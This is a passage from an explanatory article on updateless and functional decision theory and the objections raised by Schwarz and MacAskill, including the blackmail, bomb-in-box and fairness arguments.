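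Dai showed that an "updateless" agent can behave like an ordinary Bayesian, although the name suggests that it ignores evidence. When predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, the agent does best by basing each prediction on the balls that remain, which it can do because it may return a different output for each input. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version in which the agent chooses all its responses at once, as the complete plan with the highest expected utility, and then looks up the response to whatever it observes. This helps when copies of an agent receive different inputs and need to coordinate.

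Dai left open how an agent should estimate the results of computations it can't finish, and used a "mathematical intuition" module as a placeholder. His theory also poses a problem for Yudkowsky's earlier argument about the Allais paradox. An updateless agent pays Omega, so, like McClennen's resolute player, it rejects Gustafsson's assumption that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. The updateless theory therefore weakens one of the main arguments for the independence axiom, although Dai's version still uses expected utility.

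### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented the approach to a wider audience. Nate Soares was then MIRI's executive director. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to timeless decision theory. It appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading peer-reviewed journal.

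FDT's main addition was a general account of when a decision matters, which its proponents call subjunctive dependence. Two events are subjunctively dependent if both result from the same function, even if neither causes the other. The standard example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. By then he has no selfish reason to pay, so a causal or evidential decision theorist would refuse, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Under FDT, the hitchhiker pays because his decision and the driver's earlier prediction result from the same function, so she rescues him.

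Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The journal rejected the paper, and Schwarz later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagined someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because blackmailers rarely target people who refuse. Schwarz called this advice insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

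He was more confident in disputing the claim that FDT agents do better. They meet blackmailers less often, but a causal decision theorist who does meet one loses $1, while an FDT agent is ruined. He also described a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and believes his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and would be happier without them.

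A commenter replied that if predictions were perfect, an FDT agent would never face the blackmailer at all, and that if they were nearly perfect, such cases would be too rare to outweigh the benefits. Schwarz answered that his predictors were fallible, and he agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. But he thought it was better to judge an agent by how well it does in each decision problem, however it got there. In the case of the man and his father, he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents come out ahead.

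Schwarz preferred to change what agents want if the aim is to build successful ones. A causal agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and one that cares about others will cooperate with them. This works in many real situations, but it doesn't help an agent that only wants money and expects to meet Omega. Schwarz accepted that his agent would still two-box, and thought such cases practically never arise.

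### A bomb in the box

The most vivid objection to FDT is a thought experiment in the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), in which someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the chooser would take the right one. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and the chooser will never face another predictor. Under FDT, the chooser should still take the left box.

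The reasoning is the same as for the coin toss. Someone disposed to go left saves $100 almost every time and burns to death once in 10^24 cases, so before the prediction it is better to be disposed that way unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10^26. But a person who can see the bomb knows that they are in the exceptional case. MacAskill argued that someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the better one. Defenders of FDT reject this principle, which is much harder to do when it means burning to death than when it means losing $100.

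MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scottish people tend to one-box and English people to two-box. She can still do better than chance without reproducing anything like the chooser's reasoning, so an FDT agent would treat the link between its choice and her prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. The MIRI researcher Abram Demski suggested accepting this result, which is consistent but gives up the simple argument that one should copy whoever leaves with more money.

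MacAskill also questioned what counts as the same computation. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one would not, and omits it when an ordinary one would show it. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, but different things if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill concluded that there is no fact about whether Omega runs the agent's algorithm, and so no fact about what an FDT agent should do. A looser standard of similarity might handle this example, but nobody can apply FDT to difficult cases without such a standard.

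Schwarz raised a related technical problem. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent that will one-box has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, including that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general account of such suppositions. In a simple case like Newcomb's problem, everyone can see what the agent is meant to imagine, but a theory for designing AI systems needs a method that works without a human filling in the answer.

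### Fair problems

Defenders of FDT usually say that it does best on "fair" problems, where payoffs depend on an agent's decisions, not on which theory it uses. A commenter on the 2013 post about one-boxers made this more precise. Causal decision theory is best when payoffs depend only on physical acts. Timeless decision theory also handles payoffs that depend on the kind of decision an agent makes in its actual situation. Updateless decision theory extends this to what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

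This explains why each side can claim to win, but it doesn't settle which problems should count. Schwarz pointed out that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the chooser can't affect. Defining fairness therefore raises the original disagreement about acts and dispositions again.

The same exchange was still going on in 2026. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog argued that FDT agents would do worse under a government that tortured people for believing in FDT. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that one can invent such a punishment for any theory, which is why defenders restrict their claim to fair problems. That reply works for the torture example but not for the bomb problem, which is fair because the predictor responds only to what the chooser would do.

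*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating these theories as ways of being loyal to one's past self. On this view, someone might pay Omega the $100 because they would have promised to pay before the toss. This makes paying easier to understand, but a person who doesn't care about promises they never made still has no reason to pay. MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research since early 2024, and the problem of reasoning about impossible outputs remains unsolved.
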